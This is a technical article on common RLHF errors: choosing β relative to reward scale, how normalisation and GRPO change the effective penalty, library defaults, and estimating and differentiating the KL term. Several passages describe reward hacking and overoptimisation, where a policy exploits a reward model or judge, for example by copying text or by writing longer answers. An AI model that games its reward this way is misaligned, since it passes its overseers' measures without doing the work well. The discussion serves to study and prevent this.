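# Common errors in RLHF practice: unmeasured KL, overtrusted reward models and skipped supervised fine-tuning

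## How does RLHF work, and what counts as a misleading result?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good response but cannot write a formula for one. People compare responses from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Three papers from OpenAI established the usual recipe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined a pretrained language model, a reward learned from human choices and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) added supervised fine-tuning as a first stage and trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*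 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the recipe to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

### Three stages on one Reddit post

Post-training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with stray dates and encyclopedia fragments. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, names him, gives his dates in office and stops.

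A post from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues illustrates what each stage adds. A 20-year-old man is going on his first real date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example responses with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Here the examples were summaries that posters had written of their own posts. The resulting 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote a serviceable summary of the post, describing a beach date with a girl he had met a few days earlier and asking what to bring and what to do. Stiennon and colleagues point out a weakness of this stage, which is that next-token training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from the choice of a slightly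 different synonym.

In the second stage, labelers see the post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, reads the post and one summary and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labelers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that labelers will split evenly between them. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, which makes the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Researchers collect comparisons in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 pairs. For InstructGPT, labelers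 ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to choose the best of four responses and used the four-option version of the same formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a reward of 3 is meaningless unless the zero point is stated. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

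Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring summaries more probable. This stage needs prompts but no new labels. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. On the beach post, the finished policy's summary included the first-ever date, tomorrow, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves, and it ended with the poster's "Thanks!". It covers more of the post than the supervised summary, but it leaves out how the couple met and is three words longer. Readers could reasonably disagree about which is better. Over the whole test set, however, labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with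 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

### The penalised objective and its solution

Left alone, the third stage would chase the reward model's score wherever it led. The standard objective therefore charges for distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response generated by the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. E[r] is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

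To compute the KL, practitioners sample responses from the policy, divide the policy's probability for each response by the reference's, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. A response that has become e (about 2.7) times as probable contributes 1 nat, the unit of KL. A value of 6 nats corresponds to a factor of about 400, and 10 nats to about 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues held the KL to 6 nats for a model that wrote vivid 24-token continuations of stories, and to 10 for one that wrote cheerful continuations. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues could apply the KL penalty at each token.

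According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because scores far from that text are extrapolation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that the penalty would be needed even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest.

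With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Solve the formula for r, put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

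A small invented case makes the formula concrete. Suppose the reference policy can write three summaries of the beach post, with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the solution gives them 41%, 47% and 12%, at a KL of 0.3 nats. At β = 0.5 the shares become 10%, 31% and 59%, and the KL rises to 2.2 nats. The summary that the reference wrote once in a hundred attempts now dominates. If it deserved its 3, training has found something good and rare. If the 3 was a mistake of the reward model, training has amplified the mistake by exactly the same factor. (The formula contains β only in the ratio r/β, so a value of β has no fixed meaning apart from the scale of the reward.)

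The solution reweights what the reference policy can already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any reward. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice the limits come from the KL penalty and from sampling. Making a one-in-a-million response certain takes about 14 nats of KL divergence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, explains the sampling limit: reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

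Real runs approach π* but may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in a test with a known reward. After two million samples, their policies still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs with the same formula and β can therefore produce different policies.

### Algorithms, and where preference-based RLHF still applies

Several procedures can raise the reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in all three OpenAI papers, compares each reward with a separate value model's prediction and limits how far one update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one that the reward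 model scores highest, without training the policy. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, inverts the closed-form solution so that the policy can train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The reward need not come from preferences. For mathematics, logic and code, a program can often check the answer, for instance by running unit tests. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The shift towards verifiable rewards came partly from distrust of learned ones. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because its researchers had found that a neural reward model may lead to reward hacking in large runs, meaning that the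 policy finds responses that score well without being good. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice. Every training prompt had a programmatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. According to *What Broke & Why*, work on reasoning and agents now often skips preference tuning entirely.

Other current pipelines use both kinds of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, first with SFT and then with GRPO against reward models tailored to that domain's criteria, before distilling the experts into one model. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document Amazon's eight-stage recipe for an open 106-billion-parameter base model. It starts with SFT on nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, and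 then three stages of tool use. RLHF comes last and targets open-ended quality, which no hard check can measure. The team put it last because its reward is the easiest to game, and a late stage gives the policy less time to optimise against it.

RLHF in the original sense is thus still used where people care about tone, helpfulness or good writing. In the Rufus-Air recipe, the last stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on its creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Arena-Hard uses a language model to pick the better of two answers, and the reward in that last stage also came from a judge of open-ended quality. If the two judges shared a weakness, exploiting it would raise both the reward and the win rate.

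### What makes a result misleading

A training result is misleading when a metric improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not, or when the quality improves for a reason other than the one the team claims. The metric can be the reward, a benchmark score, a win rate or, as the earliest of the three OpenAI papers showed, the judgment of human raters.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model on 60,000 human labels. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. But the model mostly copied, so these scores did not show that it summarised better than people. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and a baseline that returned the first three sentences of the text beat it on both datasets, by 55 to 45 and by 60 to 40. Copied sentences are usually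 true, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 accurate, against 8 and 19 for a supervised model. Training had improved accuracy rather than skill at summarising, and the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was a fast way to check for accuracy. They also warned that evaluating a model with the same pool of labelers that trained it shows only that the training fitted those labelers.

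A real improvement can be partly credited to the wrong cause. The RLHF models of Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and length accounted for about a third of the gap in labeler preference between the two at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the large RLHF model's summaries to the human references about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before. In the same project, policies trained too hard against an early reward model kept gaining predicted reward while labelers liked their summaries less and less, a failure known as overoptimisation.

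A trade-off does not count as a misleading result if the team measures and reports it. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage produced outputs that labelers liked, but it lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues measured this drop and reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the updates. They also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. This rules out the explanation that the model had only learned the original group's quirks, though both groups may have shared the same blind spots.

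Most misleading results in RLHF come from a few habits. Teams copy β from another run without accounting for the scale of their own reward and never measure the resulting KL, or they rely on a KL term that does not restrain the policy. They train past the point where quality peaks. They take a reward model's accuracy on test comparisons as proof that it can guide training, and overlook surface features, such as length, that a policy learns to exploit. Some start reinforcement learning from a base model without SFT, and others adopt DPO believing it has none of these problems. Teams also decide whether a run worked from a win rate alone, whether from human raters or an automated judge, or mistake the effect of a bug or a library default for the effect of training.

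## What does β control, and why does its value depend on the reward's scale?

Copying β from another run goes wrong because the optimal policy depends on β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on that policy as halving β.

At the optimum, every β points of reward gap between two responses multiply the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e. With β = 0.5, a gap of half a point multiplies those odds by about 2.7, regardless of how much difference in quality half a point represents.

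In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference policy writes equally often, and β is 0.5. If the better response scores 1 point higher, the odds in its favour become e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. The optimal policy writes it 88.1% of the time, at a KL of 0.33 nats. Doubling all the rewards leaves the labels, the ranking and β unchanged, but raises the odds to about 55 to 1. The optimal policy then writes the better response 98.2% of the time, and the KL reaches 0.60 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for this reference policy.

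| Reward gap | β | Share of the better response | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 88.1% | 0.33 |

Doubling the rewards gives the same optimum as halving β, but the two changes are only approximately equivalent in a run that stops before reaching it. Doubling the rewards makes the objective and its gradients twice as large as they would be if β were halved instead. Adam-family optimisers, which are standard for language models, remove most of this difference by rescaling gradients by their recent size, but a fixed cap on the gradient does not remove it.

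### What preference data leave open

The scale of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula depends on how consistently labelers choose. A 73% preference for one summary over another corresponds to a reward gap of 1 point, and an 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2. These are the two gaps in the example above, so at β = 0.5 the preferred summary ends up at 88.1% or 98.2%, depending on how much the labelers agreed. Noisier labelers shrink the gaps, so switching to them without changing β has the same effect as raising β. Training the reward model for longer tends to have the opposite effect. When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so an overfitted model produces larger gaps than the labelers' agreement justifies.

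The reward's zero point is even more arbitrary than its scale, since it can be set separately for each prompt. Shifting it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z absorbs the constant. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt therefore can't show whether one prompt's responses deserve higher scores than another's.

This matters whenever someone averages rewards. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) scored several models of about 7 billion parameters with one reward model on four sets of prompts. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 0.07 on a set of requests for help and −3.79 on a set that includes questions inviting inappropriate answers. The paper attributes the low scores to those questions. That is plausible, but the 3.86-point difference does not measure their effect, because the training comparisons do not determine the offset between the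 two sets.

The mix of prompts can even determine which model appears better. Across all four sets, the same project's RLHF model averaged −2.11, slightly ahead of Alpaca at −2.23. Alpaca led by 0.53 points on the requests for help and by 0.25 on general web questions, but the RLHF model made up the difference on the two sets with adversarial or inappropriate questions. A test set with more ordinary questions would have put Alpaca ahead.

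Mean rewards can't be compared across reward models, whose scales and zero points can differ, or across runs that normalise rewards differently. For example, if a training script subtracts each batch's mean reward before logging, the logged mean stays at zero however much the policy improves. For a sound comparison, every policy should be scored by the same reward model on the same prompts, without normalisation, and its mean score reported relative to the reference policy's.

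### How normalisation changes the effective β

Many training scripts rescale rewards before using them, commonly by whitening, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the optimal policy, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If the standard deviation is s, training on r/s with penalty β has the same optimum as training on the raw reward r with penalty β·s, so the effective β is β·s.

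For example, scores from Mukobi and colleagues' reward model had a standard deviation s of 1.43 over responses from the original LLaMA-7B and 2.35 over responses from Alpaca. With whitening, a configured β of 0.2 would therefore amount to 0.29 in raw reward units for a run starting from LLaMA and 0.47 for one starting from Alpaca. If the four prompt sets count equally, differences between their average scores make up about two fifths of the variance in Alpaca's scores. These differences cannot affect which response to a prompt scores higher, but they increase s and so strengthen the penalty.

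If a script recomputes s on every batch, the effective β changes during training. As the policy settles on one kind of response, its scores become more similar, s shrinks, and the penalty weakens relative to the raw reward. This can happen late in a run, when the policy has already moved far from its starting point.

Mukobi and colleagues spent months tuning PPO, and their experience fits the algebra. Whitening the rewards improved performance, but shifting them to a mean of zero, across all of training or within each batch, made no noticeable difference. Their report does not establish why whitening helped. It may have brought β into a better range or steadied the gradients.

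The effect of whitening also depends on when it happens. The usual PPO implementation subtracts a KL penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. Whitening the score before this step changes its weight relative to the penalty. Many implementations also whiten the advantages, which estimate how much better each token did than expected. This doesn't change the relative weights, because the advantages already combine reward and penalty, and whitening divides both by the same number.

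*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own PPO code with several open implementations. All of them whiten advantages. Quark, Rainier, Crystal and FG-RLHF also normalise the reward, but AlpacaFarm and the paper's own code do not. A β of 0.05 in AlpacaFarm is therefore a different setting from a β of 0.05 in FG-RLHF, unless the raw rewards happen to have a standard deviation of 1.

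The same project also offers some evidence that a mismatch between β and the reward's scale doesn't always ruin a run. Its reward models had very different output ranges, yet Ivison and colleagues found PPO "quite robust" to the variation without any normalisation. This is partly expected, because a range includes any constant offset in the rewards, which has no effect on the optimum. The reward models also shared a loss function and trained for a single epoch, so the gaps between responses may have differed less than the ranges did. And a run that ends well before the optimum depends less on β than the formula implies. Reward scale is still a reason to measure the KL.

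Clipping rewards changes the effective β by different amounts for different pairs of responses. If a script caps rewards at 5, responses with raw scores of 6 and 9 both receive 5, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds under the reference policy, as if β were infinite for that pair. Two responses below the cap keep their full reward gap, so their effective β is unchanged. The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the other rewards. Ivison and colleagues gave every response that exceeded the length limit a reward of −10, which is a mild penalty if ordinary scores span 20 points and an overwhelming one if they span 1.

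GRPO normalises rewards as part of the algorithm. In the standard version, as given in *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The KL penalty is a separate term and is not divided. The effective β for a question is therefore β times that group's standard deviation, so it varies between questions.

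If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group with four correct answers out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing rewards by this widens the gap between right and wrong to 2, which makes the effective β half the configured value. With one correct answer out of eight, the standard deviation falls to 0.33, the gap grows to 3, and the effective β is a third of the configured value. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty remains, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

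The effect is stronger with learned rewards. Suppose a reward model gives eight summaries of one post nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.02. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so these tiny differences count as much as a spread of several points on another post. The effective β for that prompt is a fiftieth of the configured one, and the amplified differences may be mostly noise. A practical benefit of the method is that the reward model's overall scale no longer matters, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the GRPO advantages practically unchanged.

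### What happened when researchers varied β

Mukobi and colleagues ran PPO at ten values of β with their other settings fixed, and averaged the reward over the last 400 responses of each run.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

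In theory, reward at the optimum can only rise as β falls. Here the smallest values gave the worst rewards, which Mukobi and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Across the project's hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward at all. With a weak penalty, then, the policy may exploit the reward model, or training may diverge before the policy learns to do so.

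The peak at 0.2 is less certain than the drop below 0.15. The other settings came from the project's best run, which used a β of 0.2, so the sweep favoured that value from the start. The averages are also noisy. If the scores varied as much as the RLHF model's did on test prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.09, and the gap between the scores at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 is less than two standard errors of the difference. The fall to −2.77 at 0.1 is far too large to be sampling noise.

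Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, report an even starker contrast. In their PPO experiments with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, β = 0.2 gave the best win rate, while at 0.01 PPO ended up producing gibberish. They then changed only the reference. Instead of one SFT model, they used a model whose weights were the average of two SFT models, and with this reference 0.01 became the best value. The KL is a distance from somewhere, so a β tuned for one reference policy does not carry over to another. (They call both numbers initial coefficients, which leaves open whether β stayed there.)

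A β of 0.2 avoided gibberish, but the judge model rated the PPO-trained Llama 2 policy about equal to the SFT model it started from. The judge called 1,136 of 1,996 test comparisons ties, and the PPO policy won 50.65% with ties counted as half. On the 497 harder questions of Arena-Hard, it won 50.60%. The penalty may have kept the policy very close to the SFT model, or the policy may have moved away without improving. Measuring the realised KL would distinguish these two cases.

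Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO against two reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, both fitted to the same preference data. They tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, overall performance across their benchmarks dropped steeply as β shrank. With the larger one, a weaker penalty improved performance. They chose a β of 0.05 for the small reward model and 0.0325 for the large one.

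Their explanation, that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, is reasonable and agrees with earlier work, but their sweep does not isolate this effect. They plotted performance against β without normalising the rewards, and two reward models with different scales would also have different best values of β. Plotting performance against realised KL would separate the two explanations. The two curves would line up if scale alone were responsible, whereas the larger reward model's curve would stay high to a greater KL if that model were harder to overoptimise.

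The best β also depended on the benchmark. The lowest β scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. The preference data also came from GPT-4, so optimizing more strongly for the reward model's score moved the policy closer to the answers GPT-4 prefers.

The three projects' results rule out a universal value of β. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 as their standard setting, but the same value was among those that failed in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep. The two projects used different reward models, and Mukobi and colleagues also trained with a learning rate five times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

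### What else sets the realised KL

A policy starts at a KL of zero and moves away one update at a time, so how far it moves depends on the size and number of updates as well as on β. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) illustrate the effect of the learning rate in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models, a family of open models in a range of sizes, on the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. Some runs used the usual KL penalty. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output distribution spread out and involves no reference policy.

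Without the KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷ it trained stably and beat the SFT model, and it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The small learning rate had prevented overoptimisation, but a team that had run only the version with the bonus could easily have credited the bonus. A small learning rate was not enough for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which overoptimised without the KL penalty even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ but remained stable with it at 10⁻⁶.

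How much KL the runs used and how much they tolerated varied with model size. With the penalty, the 6.9B model trained stably with little KL. Without it, KL climbed steadily in the 1B and 6.9B models and neither collapsed at once, but the 2.8B model was severely overoptimised at similar KL values. Because the middle size did worst, there is no simple rule for scaling β or a KL target with model size. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with one random seed and say they cannot fully rule out chance as the explanation for this pattern.

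Adding training steps works in the same direction as raising the learning rate, which is why longer training brought Ziegler and colleagues' policies closer to the optimum. Ivison and colleagues tried up to three passes over their prompts and found no improvement after the first. Some of the longer runs collapsed entirely, even though β was unchanged.

Response length also matters because the KL of a response is a sum over its tokens. A drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 2.4 nats over a 48-token summary and 50 nats over a 1,000-token answer. If the reward arrives once per response and the penalty accumulates at every token, the same β restrains long answers far more than short ones. A high β can also shorten responses. Chegini and colleagues found that, with their averaged reference, it drove response length towards zero. Their policy started some distance from the reference, so it incurred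 a penalty from the first update, and an empty response would avoid that penalty because its KL is zero.

### What the libraries set by default

Most teams take β from a software library, and the defaults in popular libraries differ by more than an order of magnitude. In late-2025 releases of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, β defaulted to 0.05 in the PPO trainer and 0 in the GRPO trainer. OpenRLHF used an initial value of 0.01 for PPO. The configuration files of verl, a library for large-scale reinforcement learning, set β to 0.001 but disabled both ways of applying the penalty, within the reward and as a separate loss term.

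These defaults can't be compared directly as a measure of caution, because β multiplies different quantities. PPO code usually subtracts the scaled KL of a whole response from its reward, while GRPO code typically averages a per-token KL term and weighs it against a normalised advantage. Defaults also change between versions. TRL's GRPO trainer moved from 0.04 to 0 during 2025, so upgrading could remove the penalty from a script that relied on the default. When β is 0, the trainer does not load the reference model or log the KL.

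A default β of zero is defensible when a program checks the answers, because the reward then offers less to exploit. Lin and colleagues note that DAPO, a successor to GRPO, drops the KL term altogether, which they regard as giving up stability for exploration. The argument for zero does not apply to a reward learned from preferences. Copying β is also safe when a team reruns a recipe with the same reward model, normalisation, reference policy, response lengths and optimiser settings. Changing any of these is a reason to check the KL again.

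### Measuring the KL and steering by it

The basic remedy is to log the realised KL throughout the run, per response and per token, next to the raw reward. Even a rough curve is enough to spot gross failures. A KL near zero after hundreds of updates means the policy has hardly changed, and a sudden climb is a reason to read some of the policy's responses.

Practitioners can choose β by training at several values a factor of two or three apart, saving checkpoints, and plotting a trusted measure of quality against each checkpoint's KL. Changing the reward's scale changes which β produces a given KL, but at the optimum it does not change the curve of quality against KL. Runs with different reward normalisations can therefore share one plot if they use the same quality measure. If runs reach the same KL with different quality, the reward model or the optimisation probably differs between them.

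Where a sweep costs too much, an adaptive controller can adjust β to hold a chosen KL. Ziegler and colleagues introduced the version that later libraries copied. After each batch it computes a relative error, limited to 20% in either direction, and changes β in proportion:

e = clip((KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.100. The raw error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2% to 0.102. The limit keeps one noisy batch from disrupting the run, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling β takes 35 such updates in a row, and correcting a starting value that is ten times too small takes about 116. Ivison and colleagues used around 900 gradient steps in a whole run, so a starting value that poor could leave the policy too weakly restrained for an eighth of it.

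A controller removes the dependence on scale. If someone doubles the rewards, the KL rises above the target, and the controller raises β until it has roughly doubled too. Ivison and colleagues observe that most recent implementations have gone back to a fixed β, but some newer work still uses a controller. In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about images and videos and uses a controller to hold the average KL near 0.15 nats per token. Lin and colleagues instead raise β when the model answers most of a batch correctly and lower it when the model fails. This lets the policy explore on hard questions, but it doesn't target a particular KL, so practitioners still need to log the KL.

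Holding the KL at a target still requires choosing the target, and the Pythia results suggest that a value safe for one model can ruin another. An average KL of 6 nats can also come from a policy that has not moved on nine prompts out of ten and has moved 60 nats on the tenth. A target per response becomes stricter as answers grow longer, while a target per token allows more total drift. At 0.15 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer can be 150 nats from the reference.

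The reference can also change. In the last phase of Zhou's method, which continues training while the agent is in use, the penalty measures distance from a running average of the policy's own recent weights. The KL can then stay between 0.10 and 0.20 at every step even as the policy moves far from the SFT model. A second KL, measured from the frozen starting point, would show that drift.

Finally, a KL target limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. A policy can reach the 6-nat target by writing better summaries or by using a phrase that the reward model happens to overrate, and the controller will adjust β the same way in either case.

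## How is the KL measured, and which implementations fail to enforce it?

Sweeps over β and adaptive controllers depend on an accurate KL measurement and on a penalty in the training code that restrains the KL, and either can fail. The KL appears in a run as a logged value, as a term in the objective and as that term's gradient, but only the gradient changes the policy. A run can log the correct KL and include the correct term in its objective, yet still apply a KL gradient that averages zero.

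### What the logged number counts

Practitioners rarely record which KL they are logging. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with 1 nat equal to 1.44 bits, but response length causes more confusion than the choice of logarithm. Suppose a batch has two responses, one of 10 tokens with a total KL of 5 nats and one of 990 tokens with a total KL of 9.9 nats. The average KL per response is 7.45 nats. Dividing the batch's total KL by its total number of tokens gives 0.015 nats per token, while calculating the per-token average for each response and then averaging the two results gives 0.255. A controller with a target of 0.1 nats per token would lower β if it used 0.015 and raise β if it used 0.255. If the code also counts the padding that brings the short response up to 990 tokens, the 0.015 falls to 0.0075.

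The objective involves the same choice between a sum and a mean. PPO code usually penalises the sum over tokens, while GRPO divides each response's terms by its length, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out.

Large drift on a few prompts barely changes the batch average. If two responses in a batch of 256 go from 5 nats to 80, the average rises only from 5.0 to 5.6, which looks like noise. One response gives a poor estimate of its prompt's KL, but GRPO code can average the KL over each prompt's group of responses and log the largest group average next to the batch mean.

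### Three formulas for estimating the KL

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. Most libraries offer three formulas, which John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, described in a 2020 blog post:

K1 = ln(π/π_ref)

K2 = ½·(ln(π/π_ref))²

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to a sampled token. The same formulas also work on whole responses, but their numerical behaviour is then very different.

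In a two-token example, the policy picks the tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference picks each with probability 0.5. The true KL is 0.8·ln(1.6) + 0.2·ln(0.4) = 0.193 nats. The last column of the table shows the average gradient of each formula with respect to the first token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The true gradient of the KL is 0.222.

| Formula | If the policy samples token 1 | If it samples token 2 | Average value | Average gradient |
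|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 |

K1 and K3 average to the true KL, while K2 averages about 11% too low. A single K1 sample can be negative even though the true KL never is, and in this example the average of ten K1 samples is negative about 12% of the time. K3 is never negative. It adds π_ref/π − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples and tends to be large when K1 is low, so it cancels part of the variation in K1. The standard deviation of one sample is 0.55 for K1 and 0.20 for K3.

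The gradients rank the formulas differently. K2 has the wrong value and the right gradient. K1's gradient averages zero, so a penalty built on it does nothing except add noise. K3's 0.300 is the gradient of another quantity, the KL with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref‖π). (The literature is inconsistent about names. Most papers call KL(π‖π_ref) "reverse" and the swapped version "forward", but some use "reverse" for the swapped one.)

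### Why differentiating an estimate gives the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain the discrepancy. Changing the policy's parameters changes the log ratio of each response, and it also changes how often the policy writes each response. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so it captures only the change in the log ratios. For any unbiased estimate K, the full gradient is

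∇KL = E[∇K] + E[K·∇ln π(y)].

Putting the KL estimate K in the loss contributes E[∇K] to the gradient, while subtracting it from the reward contributes E[K·∇ln π(y)], because policy-gradient methods multiply each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. K1 belongs in the reward, where Ouyang and colleagues put it, because there it contributes the whole KL gradient, whereas in the loss its gradient averages to zero. K2 works in the loss because it is half the squared log ratio, so its gradient is the log ratio times the gradient of the log ratio, which is the same term K1 contributes through the reward.

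When K3 is used in the loss, the restraint comes entirely from the term π_ref/π − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos illustrate this by multiplying the term by a constant λ. The average value is correct for any λ, but the gradient scales with λ. In the two-token example, the logged KL is 0.193 at both λ = 2 and λ = 0, but the gradient doubles to 0.600 at λ = 2 and there is no restraint at λ = 0. A correct KL in the log is therefore no evidence that the penalty works.

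Gradient descent on K3 does lead back to the reference when there is no reward, since both versions of the KL are zero there. With a reward, it leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the formula:

π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c, which is larger than every reward, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Putting K3 in the loss can restrain the policy more or less than intended, depending on the reference. When the reference is equally likely to write either of two responses, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.5 should raise the better one to 88.1%, but K3 in the loss raises it only to 80.9%. With the three summaries of the beach post, the restraint is too weak. At β = 1, the intended penalty lets the rarest summary rise from 1% to 12%, while the swapped KL, KL(π_ref‖π), lets it reach 62%, about what the intended penalty allows at β = 0.5. The swapped KL mainly penalizes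 the policy for abandoning responses that the reference often writes, and penalizes it little for amplifying a rare one. This is a problem in RLHF, where the penalty should hold back rare responses that the reward model overrates.

Tang and Munos first tested the theory on artificial problems with 100 options. They started a policy away from the reference and trained it only to reduce the KL. Differentiating K1 made the KL rise because the updates were pure noise, while differentiating K3 reduced it, though more slowly than the correct gradient did.

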